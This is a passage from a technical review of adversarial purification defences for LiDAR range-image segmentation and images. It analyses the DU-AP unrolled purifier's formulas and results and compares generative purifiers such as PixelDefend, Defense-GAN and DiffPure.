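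However, Tweedie's formula no longer applies, because it requires independent Gaussian noise and a denoiser trained to remove it. The trained $D$ may still look like a denoiser, but nothing connects its residual to a density. Training also does not guarantee convergence in general. The designer knows only the average error after exactly $K$ rounds on data like the training set. Running the purifier for more rounds, or on a different kind of perturbation, takes it outside the conditions it was trained for.

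### What the denoiser should practise on

The denoiser's training inputs affect robustness at least as much as the form of $R$. Adding Gaussian noise to clean inputs is the simplest choice, because it requires no attack, labels or downstream network. But, as the weighted-sum example showed, Gaussian noise poorly approximates a perturbation of the same length that an attacker has aimed in one direction.

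In a range image of 65,536 pixels, noise with standard deviation 0.1 almost always has a length within 0.3 of 25.6, but its component in any one direction is typically only about 0.1. Training inputs therefore almost never contain a large movement in a chosen direction, so the training loss barely measures how the denoiser responds to one.

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, study this concentration in the denoisers themselves. They use the *typical set*, the small region that contains nearly all the noise a high-dimensional Gaussian produces. Slightly altering a noisy image can move its noise outside that region, and the denoiser then fails. The same alteration also transfers between convolutional networks, transformers, unrolled networks and plug-and-play methods. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the models all having learned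 the same Gaussian distribution. If so, an attacker without the purifier could train a substitute of a different design and still find perturbations that work.

Their remedy is to draw training noise from a wider region. They report that this makes denoisers more robust and slightly improves ordinary denoising, whereas adversarial training usually makes it worse. But their attacks are designed to spoil the denoised picture. Someone attacking a purifier wants a wrong label, which even a clean-looking picture can produce, so wider sampling may help a purifier less than it helps a denoiser.

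Training $D$ on pairs of attacked and clean inputs removes the mismatch. The loss is $\mathbb E\|D(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta)-x_{\text{clean}}\|_2^2$, where $\delta$ comes from PGD or another attack. The $D$ that minimises this loss returns the average of the clean inputs that could have produced the received input under that attack, so it can learn to subtract patterns that a Gaussian denoiser would keep as texture. The training set also needs unattacked inputs, or $D$ will subtract a perturbation that isn't there.

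The purifier then depends on the attack that produced its training set, as the perturbation model in AAOpt does. The designer can prepare for an adaptive attacker by recomputing the attacks against the purifier and network together throughout training, but this is adversarial training applied to the purifier, and it takes as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

Either kind of input can go with a different loss. Liao and colleagues (2018) found that denoisers trained on pixel error left a small residue, which grew as it passed through the layers of the classifier. They therefore compared the classifier's response to the denoised image with its response to the clean one:

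$$\mathbb E\,\big\|f_\ell(D(y))-f_\ell(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|_1 ,$$

where $f_\ell$ is the output of a chosen layer, or the final scores. This loss addresses a gap in the MAP objective, which leaves out the downstream network entirely. It penalises a tiny error that the classifier would amplify and mostly ignores a large one that has no effect on it. But the purifier now needs the network during training, and may not suit a replacement. It can also return images that are less accurate pixel by pixel, which matters if anything else uses them.

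### Convergence is easier than robustness

In purification, plug-and-play rounds converge under a mild condition on the denoiser's *Lipschitz constant* $\ell$, the most by which it multiplies the distance between any two inputs. If $\ell<1+1/b$, the rounds converge to the same point from any start. This is the same bound as the earlier limit on how much a denoiser may enlarge a perturbation.

Other solvers benefit from the identity operator too. Tan and colleagues give a convergence theorem for Douglas–Rachford splitting, a close relative of ADMM. The theorem requires a limit on how quickly the residual $D(x)-x$ changes and a *strongly convex* data term, one that curves upward in every direction. They note that the data term in most inverse problems is not strongly convex because the sensor misses some directions completely. With the identity operator, the data term is the squared distance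 $\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2$, which is always strongly convex.

Without such conditions, the result can depend on when the algorithm stops. Tan and colleagues blurred ten images, added 3% noise and restored them with DPIR, which has no convergence guarantee, and with five methods that have one. DPIR's image quality declined in later rounds and eventually became unstable, while the other methods settled. In Reehorst and Schniter's deblurring tests with the TNRD network, two RED variants seemed to end in a cycle instead of settling on a single image. If a purifier did this, the label could depend on whether the designer chose 50 rounds or 51.

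A denoiser is *non-expansive* if $\ell\le1$, meaning it never moves two inputs further apart. This property is relevant both to convergence, which concerns only repeated rounds on one received input, and to robustness, which concerns a clean input and an attacked one.

The proximal operator of a convex $R$ is always non-expansive, and the proof is short. Let $u=\operatorname{prox}_R(v)$ and $u'=\operatorname{prox}_R(v')$. At the minimum, $v-u$ is a slope of $R$ at $u$, and $v'-u'$ is a slope at $u'$. The slopes of a convex function never decrease along a line, so

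$$\big[(v-u)-(v'-u')\big]^{\top}(u-u')\ge0 ,\quad\text{and hence}\quad (v-v')^{\top}(u-u')\ge\|u-u'\|_2^2 .$$

The left side of the second inequality is at most $\|v-v'\|_2\,\|u-u'\|_2$, so $\|u-u'\|_2\le\|v-v'\|_2$.

*Regularization by denoising* (2024), a Bayesian treatment of RED, adds the condition that no eigenvalue of the denoiser's Jacobian exceeds 1 in magnitude. Together with the Jacobian's symmetry, this also makes the denoiser non-expansive.

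Designers usually encourage the property in trained networks by penalising the Jacobian at noisy training images. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the property then holds only locally, so an attacker can look for inputs where it fails.

### What a non-expansive purifier guarantees

If the denoiser is non-expansive, the whole plug-and-play purifier is too, because its other step only takes averages. The remaining perturbation therefore has the same $\ell_2$ bound as with an exact convex regulariser.

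The bound doesn't require the perturbation to shrink, since a purifier that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The bound also compares two purified inputs, so it doesn't measure the detail that purification removes from a clean input.

Non-expansiveness does little to protect the label. If the classifier correctly labels every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $P(x_{\text{clean}})$, then no attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ can succeed. But a classifier that correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x_{\text{clean}}$ would be safe from the same attacks without a purifier. Non-expansiveness therefore helps only if purification moves clean inputs further from the classifier's decision boundary.

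A purifier can even cause a misclassification while shrinking the perturbation. Suppose that clean inputs have two equal pixels, and the classifier labels an input positive if its first pixel is above zero. The clean input is $(0.2,\,0.2)$, and the attacker subtracts 0.6 from the second pixel, giving $(0.2,\,-0.4)$. Without purification, the classifier still gives the correct label. A purifier that applies the exact rule for clean data moves the input to the nearest point with equal pixels, $(-0.1,\,-0.1)$, and the label becomes negative. This purifier is the proximal operator of a convex function, its prior is correct, and it reduces the distance to the clean input from 0.6 to 0.42, but it also spreads the perturbation to the only pixel the classifier uses.

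Requiring the purifier to shrink all distances, with $\ell<1$, doesn't solve this, because it would also bring clean inputs of different classes closer together and could leave at most one clean input unchanged.

Even with $\ell=1$, a purifier that leaves two clean images unchanged can't remove a perturbation that moves one straight towards the other. Because the purifier is non-expansive, it can't move their midpoint further from either image, and the midpoint is the only point that satisfies both limits. The same argument applies to every weighted average of the two images.

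To correct such inputs, a purifier has to move some nearby inputs further apart. When $\sigma=0.1$ m, the ideal Gaussian denoiser does this around 19.85 m, the midpoint between the pole and the wall. It multiplies the distance between two nearby readings on either side of the midpoint by 2.25, moving one towards the pole and the other towards the wall. This moves readings towards a real surface instead of an average of the two, but an attacker who can push a reading across the midpoint can also change which surface it moves towards.

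## A small unrolled purifier for LiDAR segmentation

DU-AP (Deep Unrolled Adversarial Purification) combines half-quadratic splitting with a trained denoiser to clean LiDAR range images. It runs a fixed number of iterations, whose parameters are set by training. Researchers began training solvers this way about fifteen years before DU-AP, originally to save computing time.

### Deep unrolling

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, introduced deep unrolling to speed up a solver for sparse coding, which describes an image patch $y$ as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. If the patterns are the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, the code $c$ minimises

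$$\tfrac12\|y-\Phi c\|_2^2+\lambda\|c\|_1 .$$

This is a squared data term with a sparsity regulariser, and $\Phi$ acts as the forward operator. The standard solver, iterative shrinkage-thresholding (ISTA), is a form of proximal gradient descent. It repeats

$$c\leftarrow\operatorname{shrink}_{\lambda/L}\!\Big(\tfrac1L\Phi^{\top}y+\big(I-\tfrac1L\Phi^{\top}\Phi\big)c\Big),$$

where $L$ is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$. Every round multiplies by fixed matrices and then applies the shrinking rule to each entry, much as a layer of a neural network multiplies by weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Gregor and LeCun wrote out a fixed number of rounds as the layers of a network and made the matrices and thresholds trainable:

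$$c\leftarrow\operatorname{shrink}_{\theta}\big(W_e\,y+S\,c\big).$$

All layers share the same $W_e$, $S$ and $\theta$. Gregor and LeCun trained these parameters by computing the exact codes of many patches with a conventional solver, then adjusting them to bring the network's output as close as possible to those codes.

On patches of 10 × 10 pixels, one learned round was as accurate as 18 rounds of FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, when the dictionary had 100 patterns, and as accurate as 35 rounds when it had 400. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier had an error rate of 1.42% with codes from ten rounds of a similar learned solver and 1.33% with exact codes, which took about 18 times as long to compute.

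The learned network is faster than ISTA because its matrices only have to work for inputs like the training patches, whereas ISTA's work for any input. Gregor and LeCun also warn that the network may not approach the true code if it runs for more rounds than they trained it for. These limits are more serious for a defence than for a feature extractor, because an attacker can choose inputs unlike the training data.

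Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) describe the general method in *Algorithm Unrolling*. Each iteration of an algorithm becomes a network layer, and constants such as step sizes and prior weights become trainable parameters. The layers can share parameters or have their own. Monga and colleagues argue that unrolled networks need fewer parameters and less training data than generic ones, and they expect better generalisation, because the algorithm already contains knowledge that a generic network would have to learn.

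It's less clear how much the algorithm contributes in purification. With the identity as the forward operator, proximal gradient descent already finishes in one round, so there is no slow solver to speed up. Any benefit from several stages must therefore come from training them.

### LENet and the range image

The network that DU-AP protects is LENet, which Jiao, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RangeSeg*. It has 4.7 million parameters and processes about 26 scans per second. For a point with coordinates $(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ at distance $r$ from the sensor, the projection computes a column and a row:

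$$\text{column}=\tfrac12\Big[1-\tfrac1\pi\arctan(p_2,p_1)\Big]\cdot\text{width},\qquad \text{row}=\Big[1-\frac{\arcsin(p_3/r)+f_{\text{down}}}{f_{\text{up}}+f_{\text{down}}}\Big]\cdot\text{height}.$$

The angles $f_{\text{up}}$ and $f_{\text{down}}$ are how far the sensor sees above and below the horizontal. (Jiao and colleagues print $f_{\text{up}}$ in the numerator, which is correct only if the two angles are equal.)

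Each row holds the measurements of one laser channel as the sensor rotates. With 1,024 columns, each pixel covers 0.35 degrees, so neighbouring pixels in a row are about 12 cm apart on a surface facing the sensor at 20 m.

### The objective and the data step

DU-AP's objective combines the learned regulariser $R$ with the penalty on differences between horizontal neighbours:

$$\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+\lambda R(x)+\mu\|\nabla_h x\|_2^2 .$$

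Gkillas and colleagues say these neighbours belong to neighbouring sensor channels. In their notation, however, each row of the image is a channel, so horizontal neighbours come from the same channel at slightly different angles. They implement the term with a circular convolution, which also fits this reading, because a full rotation joins the two ends of a row but nothing joins the top of the image to the bottom.

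The horizontal term suits roads and walls, where distance changes gradually, but it blurs the edges of objects. For example, a car might be 10 m away, in front of a wall at 20 m. With $b=1$ and $\mu=0.25$, solving the $x$-step exactly moves the last car pixel about 1.5 m farther away and the first wall pixel about 1.5 m closer, even if both $y$ and $z$ show the edge correctly. Both points then lie in empty space. The denoiser has to correct these errors, or training has to keep $\mu$ small.

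DU-AP doesn't solve the $x$-step exactly and takes a single gradient step instead. (In the formula for the split problem, Gkillas and colleagues give $R$ the weight $\mu$, but it's $\lambda$ again in the next.) The cost in the $x$-step is

$$\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+\tfrac b2\|z-x\|_2^2+\mu\|\nabla_h x\|_2^2 ,$$

and differentiating it gives the update

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\Big[(x-y)+b\,(x-z)+2\mu\nabla_h^{\top}\nabla_h x\Big]$$

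with step size $\eta$. Without the horizontal term, $\eta=1/(1+b)$ gives exactly the weighted average of $y$ and $z$. A smaller $\eta$ keeps part of the previous estimate.

The update that Gkillas and colleagues print is different:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\Big[(x-y)+b\,z+\mu\nabla_h^{\top}\nabla_h x\Big].$$

The printed step gives the auxiliary copy $z$ the wrong sign and omits the term $bx$. It also omits a factor of 2, but this is harmless because $\mu$ can absorb it. Suppose a LiDAR pixel reads 20.3 m, the denoiser outputs 20.0 m and the surrounding row is flat, so the horizontal term is zero. Starting from $x=y$ with $b=1$ and $\eta=0.25$, the correct step gives 20.225 m, while the printed one gives 15.3 m. If we repeat the step with $z$ fixed, the correct version converges to 20.15 m, halfway between the reading and the denoiser's output, while the printed version converges to 0.3 m.

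A trained network could still compensate for the error. DU-AP replaces $\nabla_h^{\top}\nabla_h$ with a trainable convolution along each row, whose central weight can supply the missing $bx$. If $b$ is trainable too, a negative value corrects the sign of $z$. We therefore can't tell from the good results whether the mistake is only in the printed formula or also in the code.

If training did correct the formula in this way, $b$ would no longer be the penalty weight from the derivation. That would weaken the claim that DU-AP is explainable, which depends on each layer corresponding to a step of the optimisation. The obvious check would be to look at the trained values of $b$, $\eta$ and the row convolution, but Gkillas and colleagues don't report them.

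### The denoiser and its size

The denoising step is $z=G_\theta(x)$, where $G_\theta$ is a five-layer convolutional network. Each layer has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. Gkillas and colleagues use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off 5% of the units during training.

DU-AP alternates between the gradient step and the denoiser for $K=5$ stages. Each output pixel of the denoiser depends on an 11 × 11 window of its input, and five passes extend this window to 51 × 51. Unrolled, DU-AP is a network with 25 convolutional layers that mixes the received image back in once every five layers.

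Gkillas and colleagues give its size as 0.05 million parameters, which doesn't match this description. The three middle layers are 3 × 3 convolutions from 64 channels to 64 channels, with $9\times64\times64=36{,}864$ weights each. The first layer expands a single-channel image to 64 channels and the last reduces it to one, with 576 weights each. Even if all five stages share one denoiser, the total is 111,744 weights, or 0.11 million. Separate denoisers would need 0.56 million. About 43 filters per layer would give the reported figure.

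The purifier is much smaller than LENet in either case. But even by the published figures, it adds 0.05 million parameters to LENet's 4 million, an increase of 1.25% rather than the claimed less than 1%.

Sharing a denoiser across stages saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. If the denoiser works at full resolution, five passes over a 64 × 1,024 image need about 37 billion multiplications per scan, so the parameter count alone can't support the claim of real-time performance.

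### Results on SemanticPOSS and SemanticKITTI

The usual score for segmentation is *intersection over union* (IoU). For a given class, let TP be the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to it, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

If 100 pixels belong to cars and the network labels 90 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is $80/(80+10+20)=0.73$. The scores below are averages over classes, so a rare class such as rubbish bins counts as much as the road.

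Besides SemanticKITTI, Gkillas and colleagues used SemanticPOSS, a smaller dataset recorded on a university campus with a 40-channel sensor. Its range images have 40 rows and 1,800 columns. The attack was PGD, aimed only at LENet.

They compared DU-AP with two other defences. One was adversarial retraining, using a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022 for another segmentation network, RangeNet++. The other was ATOP, a purifier with about 5 million parameters that was originally designed for photographs. ATOP combines adversarial training with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network.

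| Benchmark | $\epsilon$ | No defence | DU-AP | Retraining | ATOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS (clean 0.527) | 3 | 0.398 | 0.471 | 0.449 | 0.458 |
| | 6 | 0.365 | 0.460 | 0.431 | 0.445 |
| | 9 | 0.344 | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.438 |
| SemanticKITTI (clean 0.647) | 3 | 0.501 | 0.609 | 0.564 | 0.587 |
| | 6 | 0.469 | 0.593 | 0.557 | 0.574 |
| | 9 | 0.417 | 0.575 | 0.531 | 0.561 |

DU-AP has the best score in every row. On SemanticPOSS at $\epsilon=6$, the attack lowers the score by 0.162 and DU-AP restores 0.095 of that, or 59%. Across the three budgets, DU-AP restores 57% to 59% of the loss on SemanticPOSS and 69% to 74% on SemanticKITTI, so the claim that it consistently restores over 60% is true only for SemanticKITTI. ATOP restores 47% to 51% on SemanticPOSS and 59% to 63% on SemanticKITTI.

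DU-AP leads ATOP by between 0.013 and 0.022. Gkillas and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it's hard to know how much of this lead is chance. They also had to adapt ATOP to range images themselves, and a better adaptation might have closed the gap. It's still encouraging that such a small purifier even comes close to one with 5 million parameters.

The average hides large differences between classes. On SemanticPOSS at $\epsilon=6$, DU-AP has the highest score in nine of the 13 classes. The attack reduces the IoU for rubbish bins from 0.422 to 0.016, and DU-AP brings it back to 0.304. DU-AP helps less with cars, where the attack reduces the IoU from 0.787 to 0.417. DU-AP raises it to 0.547 and retraining raises it to 0.671, so DU-AP restores about a third of the loss and retraining about two thirds. For a self-driving vehicle, the result on cars could easily matter more than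 the average.

The SemanticKITTI test data may also overlap with the training data. Gkillas and colleagues describe the standard split as sequences 00 to 04 for training, 05 for validation and 06 to 08 for testing. But Jiao and colleagues follow the benchmark's usual split, which uses 00 to 10 except 08 for training, 08 for validation and 11 to 21 for testing. If the pretrained LENet came from that split, it was trained on two of the three test sequences, 06 and 07. The clean score would be too high, and the attacked and purified scores might be as well.

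### The demo vehicle

Gkillas and colleagues also ran DU-AP on a test vehicle with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin embedded computer and a 16-channel LiDAR. They recorded a 20-minute drive through a city. These scans had no labels, so they used LENet's predictions on the clean scans as the correct labels, which makes the clean IoU 1 by construction.

| $\epsilon$ | No defence | DU-AP | Retraining | ATOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
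| 1 | 0.437 | 0.541 | 0.461 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.361 | 0.437 | 0.384 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.401 | 0.357 | 0.387 |

DU-AP again performs best, but it restores only 18%, 12% and 11% of the loss, measured from a clean score of 1. Even under the weakest attack, the purified predictions are far from the clean ones. Gkillas and colleagues' conclusion that the method efficiently recovers accuracy on the vehicle seems too generous.

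These scores measure agreement with LENet's labels on the clean scans, including its mistakes. LENet was trained on 64-channel scans and not fine-tuned for the new sensor, so it probably made many. If it labelled a van as a building on the clean scan, a purifier scores higher for restoring the "building" label.

The labels may also be biased against retraining. If they came from the original LENet, the retrained network loses points wherever it disagrees with the original, even when it's right. The result is weak support for the claim that DU-AP adapts to a new sensor better than retraining does. It's somewhat better evidence for DU-AP over ATOP, because both purifiers feed the same network.

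### Is the budget per pixel or for the whole image?

The budgets of 3, 6 and 9 are hard to interpret because the DU-AP paper calls them $\ell_2$ limits but its formula caps each pixel separately. On a 64 × 1,024 image, the per-pixel cap allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm up to 256 times larger.

The later LiDAR-SHIELD tests strongly suggest that $\epsilon$ is the length of the whole perturbation. In those tests, Gkillas and colleagues explicitly limit the perturbation's overall norm, and LENet's scores on SemanticKITTI match the DU-AP paper's at all three budgets. With a max-norm budget of only 0.1, LENet scores 43.9, lower than its 46.9 at $\epsilon=6$. If the DU-AP attack at $\epsilon=6$ let every pixel move by 6, it would have had sixty times that budget yet done less damage.

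The step size may explain how the per-pixel formula could produce whole-image results. LiDAR-SHIELD takes 40 steps of length $\epsilon/40$, so neither the whole perturbation nor the change to any one pixel can be longer than $\epsilon$. If the DU-AP attack used the same steps, its per-pixel limit would never take effect. The two attacks would then agree if the DU-AP attack divided the gradient by its length, rather than by its squared length as printed. This explanation is a guess, because the DU-AP paper gives neither the step size nor the number of steps.

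If the budget applies to the whole image, a budget of 6 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of $6/256=0.023$ per pixel, or 2.3 cm if the pixel values are in metres. Even a budget of 9 gives only 0.035. In that case, DU-AP was tested on small changes across the scan, which are much easier to correct than shifts of several metres.

Under this reading, the vehicle's smaller budgets also allow larger changes per pixel than they appear to. If its 16-row images were 1,024 pixels wide, they had a quarter as many pixels as a 64-row image of the same width. A budget of 3 would then change the average pixel as much as a budget of 6 does on SemanticKITTI.

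### Stronger attacks on range images

In the DU-AP paper, Gkillas and colleagues argue that attackers should perturb the range image directly, because projecting a perturbed point cloud moves points between pixels and rounds their positions. On SemanticPOSS, their 3D attack lowers IoU from 0.527 to 0.444, while the range-image attack lowers it to 0.365. They don't give the 3D attack's budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the projection.

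LiDAR-SHIELD makes such attacks easier to run on different networks. The network stays in its own software environment, and the testing program uses three web requests to get its basic information, outputs and gradients. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 6, LENet and two other range-image networks, CENet and FIDNet, each lost about 28% of their score on SemanticKITTI, so the weakness isn't unique to LENet.

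Attacks with larger max-norm budgets did more harm. Gkillas and colleagues report that a budget of 0.5 reduced LENet's score to 34.7 on SemanticKITTI and 28.8 on SemanticPOSS. Square Attack, with a budget of 0.3, reduced the SemanticKITTI score to 19.5. A budget of 0.3 allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to 76.8, more than eight times the largest in the DU-AP tests.

DU-AP's horizontal term also penalises Square Attack's perturbations only lightly because of their shape. If every pixel independently moves up or down by $\epsilon$, the squared difference between horizontal neighbours averages $2\epsilon^2$. If the perturbation instead consists of blocks 16 pixels wide that alternate between up and down, the average is $\epsilon^2/4$, an eighth as much, so the learned denoiser would have to detect the blocks.

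All of these networks were undefended, so nobody has published a test of DU-AP against the stronger attacks. LiDAR-SHIELD could run one fairly easily. A service that treats DU-AP and LENet as a single model would return gradients through both, which would also provide the adaptive attack missing from the original evaluation.

Bouras and colleagues, who include two of DU-AP's designers, report even greater damage from small budgets. They attacked CENet with SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation networks. With a nominal max-norm budget of 0.016, the attack reduced mIoU by 91.6% and lowered the IoU for cars from 42.06 to 0.01.

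These figures are not directly comparable with LiDAR-SHIELD's. Bouras and colleagues attacked scans from a generative model, on which CENet scored only 9.19 mIoU before any attack, and their pixel values may be on a different scale. The largest change they measured was 0.033, about twice the nominal budget. Still, the result suggests that ordinary PGD may badly underestimate how much a small perturbation can harm a segmentation network.

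Their own attack generates whole scans with a diffusion model. It also gives the model a map of the labels the scene should have, and works on a compressed version of the image. The first 25 of the 50 denoising steps run normally so that the scene can take shape. After each later step, the attack moves the compressed image a fixed distance in the direction that increases the segmentation loss.

At medium strength, this attack lowered CENet's score by 46.8% and RangeNet++'s by 40.1%, although it used only CENet's gradients. SegPGD at its smallest budget lowered CENet's score slightly more (53.3%) but RangeNet++'s much less (21.7%).

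The most important difference for a purifier is that, at high strength, the budgeted attacks leave fine noise across the range image, while the diffusion attack produces smooth surfaces that fit the scene. DU-AP's horizontal term can't do much about a smooth distortion, and its data term keeps the estimate close to the false geometry. Bouras and colleagues didn't test any purifiers, so how badly DU-AP would do against this attack is unknown. The attacker would also have to replace the entire scan, which requires more control over the vehicle than shifting some of its measurements.

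### Missing tests

The most useful missing figure is the IoU of clean scans after purification. In normal driving, nearly all scans are clean, and DU-AP processes every one. On SemanticPOSS, it raises IoU by 0.095 under attack at $\epsilon=6$. If it also lowered clean IoU by 0.02, it would reduce the average score unless more than 17% of scans were under attack. An operator might accept that loss for protection against rare attacks, but would need to know how large it is.

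The published scores are only a rough guide to how much DU-AP lowers the score on clean scans. A straight line through its three SemanticPOSS scores reaches 0.48 at $\epsilon=0$, well below the clean score of 0.527. On SemanticKITTI, the same calculation gives 0.63, compared with a clean score of 0.647. But the undefended score falls much faster between budgets of 0 and 3 than between 3 and 9, and the purified score may do the same. If so, these lines overestimate the loss.

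Gkillas and colleagues also don't state the training loss or describe the attacks in the training set. These details matter because a purifier trained through LENet may not suit another network, and one trained on the PGD settings used in the test may do much worse against other attacks.

They also report no latency on any hardware. A rotating LiDAR often produces ten scans a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per scan for purification, segmentation and everything that follows.

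Two simple comparisons would show whether unrolling helps. One is to vary $K$, since a single stage would need only a fifth of the denoiser's arithmetic. The other is to train an ordinary convolutional network of the same size on the same data. Such a plain denoiser could plausibly match DU-AP, because for an exact regulariser with a squared data term, one denoising step can replace the whole alternation. DU-AP's success may well come mostly from training a small network for the task, with the surrounding optimisation problem contributing little.

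## Generative purifiers and the same objective

DU-AP's denoiser is a small network trained to clean one kind of LiDAR image. A generative purifier takes its prior from a network trained to generate realistic data, which usually makes the purifier much larger. Most generative purifiers still balance closeness to the received input $y$ against plausibility, and several are explicitly formulated this way.

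### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, took their prior from PixelCNN, a network that gives every image an explicit probability. PixelCNN goes through the image row by row and predicts each colour value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) .$$

PixelCNN typically assigned adversarial images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, even though its training involved neither the attacks nor the classifier. Random perturbations also lowered the probability but harmed classification much less. A low probability is therefore a sign that an image has been altered, but it doesn't show that the alteration is dangerous.

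PixelDefend looks for the most probable image in a box around the received one:

$$P(y)=\arg\max_x\;p(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-y\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{def}} .$$

Maximising $p(x)$ within a box around the input is the hard-limit objective with $R(x)=-\log p(x)$. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 16 levels out of 255. They deliberately overestimated the attacker's budget so that the box would contain the clean image. If the real budget is 8 levels, a purified value can end up 24 levels from the clean one. With a very large box, every input would turn into the same image, the most probable one under the model.

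Song and colleagues couldn't solve this problem exactly. A standard gradient-based optimiser lowered the image's probability from most of its random starting points. PixelDefend instead sets each value in PixelCNN's order, choosing the most probable one within the limit given the values already set. This greedy search can miss the most probable image. Suppose the first pixel has value A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the best next pixel has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. The greedy search picks A and reaches a joint probability of 0.30, but starting with B would have reached 0.36.

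Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used the generator of a GAN as the prior. The generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers, the code $c$, into an image. Defense-GAN searches for the code whose image lies closest to the received one:

$$P(y)=G(c^*),\qquad c^*=\arg\min_c\;\tfrac12\|y-G(c)\|_2^2 .$$

The data term is the usual squared distance. The regulariser is zero for images the generator can produce and infinite for all others, so $\lambda$ has no effect and the purifier projects $y$ onto the generator's outputs.

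The generator's outputs form a curved surface, so gradient descent on the code can stop at a poor match. Defense-GAN therefore tries several random starting codes and keeps the best result. Samangouei and colleagues warn that the numbers of steps and restarts are critical and may be hard to choose without knowing the attack. They add that a badly trained GAN would spoil clean images too. Mode collapse is a common training failure in which the generator never learns to produce some kinds of image. Defense-GAN would then replace a clean image of a missing kind with an image of another kind.

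If the generator's outputs formed a flat 100-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, projecting onto it would leave $\sqrt{100/3072}\approx18\%$ of the length of a random perturbation, but all of a perturbation that lay along the surface.

### How DiffPure works

The diffusion model in DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, comes with a schedule for gradually turning an image into noise, as time $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and a network that can reverse the process. If $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which noise enters, the share of the original image's variance that is left at time $t$ is

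$$\alpha(t)=\exp\Big(-\int_0^t\beta(u)\,du\Big).$$

DiffPure begins by jumping straight to a chosen time $t^*$:

$$v=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;y+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;w,$$

where $w$ is Gaussian noise with unit variance. It then works back to time 0 in small steps of length $h$. In the simplest solver, each step is

$$v\leftarrow v+\tfrac{h}{2}\beta(t)\big[v+2s_\theta(v,t)\big]+\sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\;w ,$$

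with fresh noise $w$ every time. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score. Each step thus enlarges the image slightly to undo the earlier shrinking, moves it towards more plausible images and adds a little new noise. At time 0, the result $v$ becomes the purified image $x$.

The table below shows how much noise this involves, assuming the common schedule in which $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. The last column gives the noise's standard deviation relative to the shrunken image, on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

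| $t^*$ | Nie and colleagues used it for | Factor on the image | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ attack | 0.97 | 33 |
| 0.1 | CIFAR-10, max-norm attack | 0.95 | 43 |
| 0.15 | ImageNet | 0.89 | 66 |
| 0.5 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0.28 | 435 |

DiffPure uses the received input $y$ only in its first step, to make the noisy image $v$. The reverse process gets all its information about $y$ from $v$, and no later step pulls the image back towards $y$. Half-quadratic splitting, by contrast, averages $y$ into the estimate in every round.

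### A sample instead of a MAP estimate

With an exact score, the reverse process samples a clean image from $p(x\mid v)$, the distribution of clean images $x$ given the noisy image $v$. DiffPure therefore treats all the corruption in $v$ as its own Gaussian noise, including the attacker's perturbation.

For data with a Gaussian prior, this leads back to the familiar objective. Leave out the shrinking, so that $v=y+\sigma w$, and let the prior have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. The average purified value is then

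$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-m),$$

which is exactly the MAP estimate for a squared data term with $\lambda=\sigma^2$. For the LiDAR pixel that reads 20.30 m, with a prior of $20.0\pm0.1$ m and $\sigma=0.2$ m, the average output is again 20.06 m. But individual outputs scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.10 m. So even though DiffPure has no explicit data term, its noise level does the work of the prior weight.

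The methods differ more when several distinct answers are plausible. The pixel in the earlier example is equally likely to belong to a pole at 19.7 m or a wall at 20.0 m. If it reads 19.90 m, the MAP estimate is always the wall, which is closer to the reading. The ideal denoiser with $\sigma=0.1$ m returns 19.95 m, which lies between the two surfaces. DiffPure would return one of the two surfaces in every run, the wall in 67% of runs and the pole in the rest.

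This is less reliable than sampling directly from the posterior. If the perturbation were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the probability of the wall given the reading would be 82%. DiffPure adds more noise of the same size before drawing its sample, which discards some of the evidence.

Sampling has one advantage over looking for the single most probable image, which may be very untypical. The most probable draw of Gaussian noise, for example, is all zeros, which looks nothing like noise. A sampler with a good model returns typical images, whereas PixelDefend with a large box would return the same image for every input. However, two sampling runs on one input can produce different images, and the classifier may label them differently.

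### Too little noise or too much

These are the chances that DiffPure returns the wall for the same pixel when an attacker has moved a wall point to 19.90 m and when nobody has altered it.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Attacked reading, 19.90 m | Clean reading, 20.00 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 83% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 m | 67% | 90% |
| 0.2 m | 57% | 69% |

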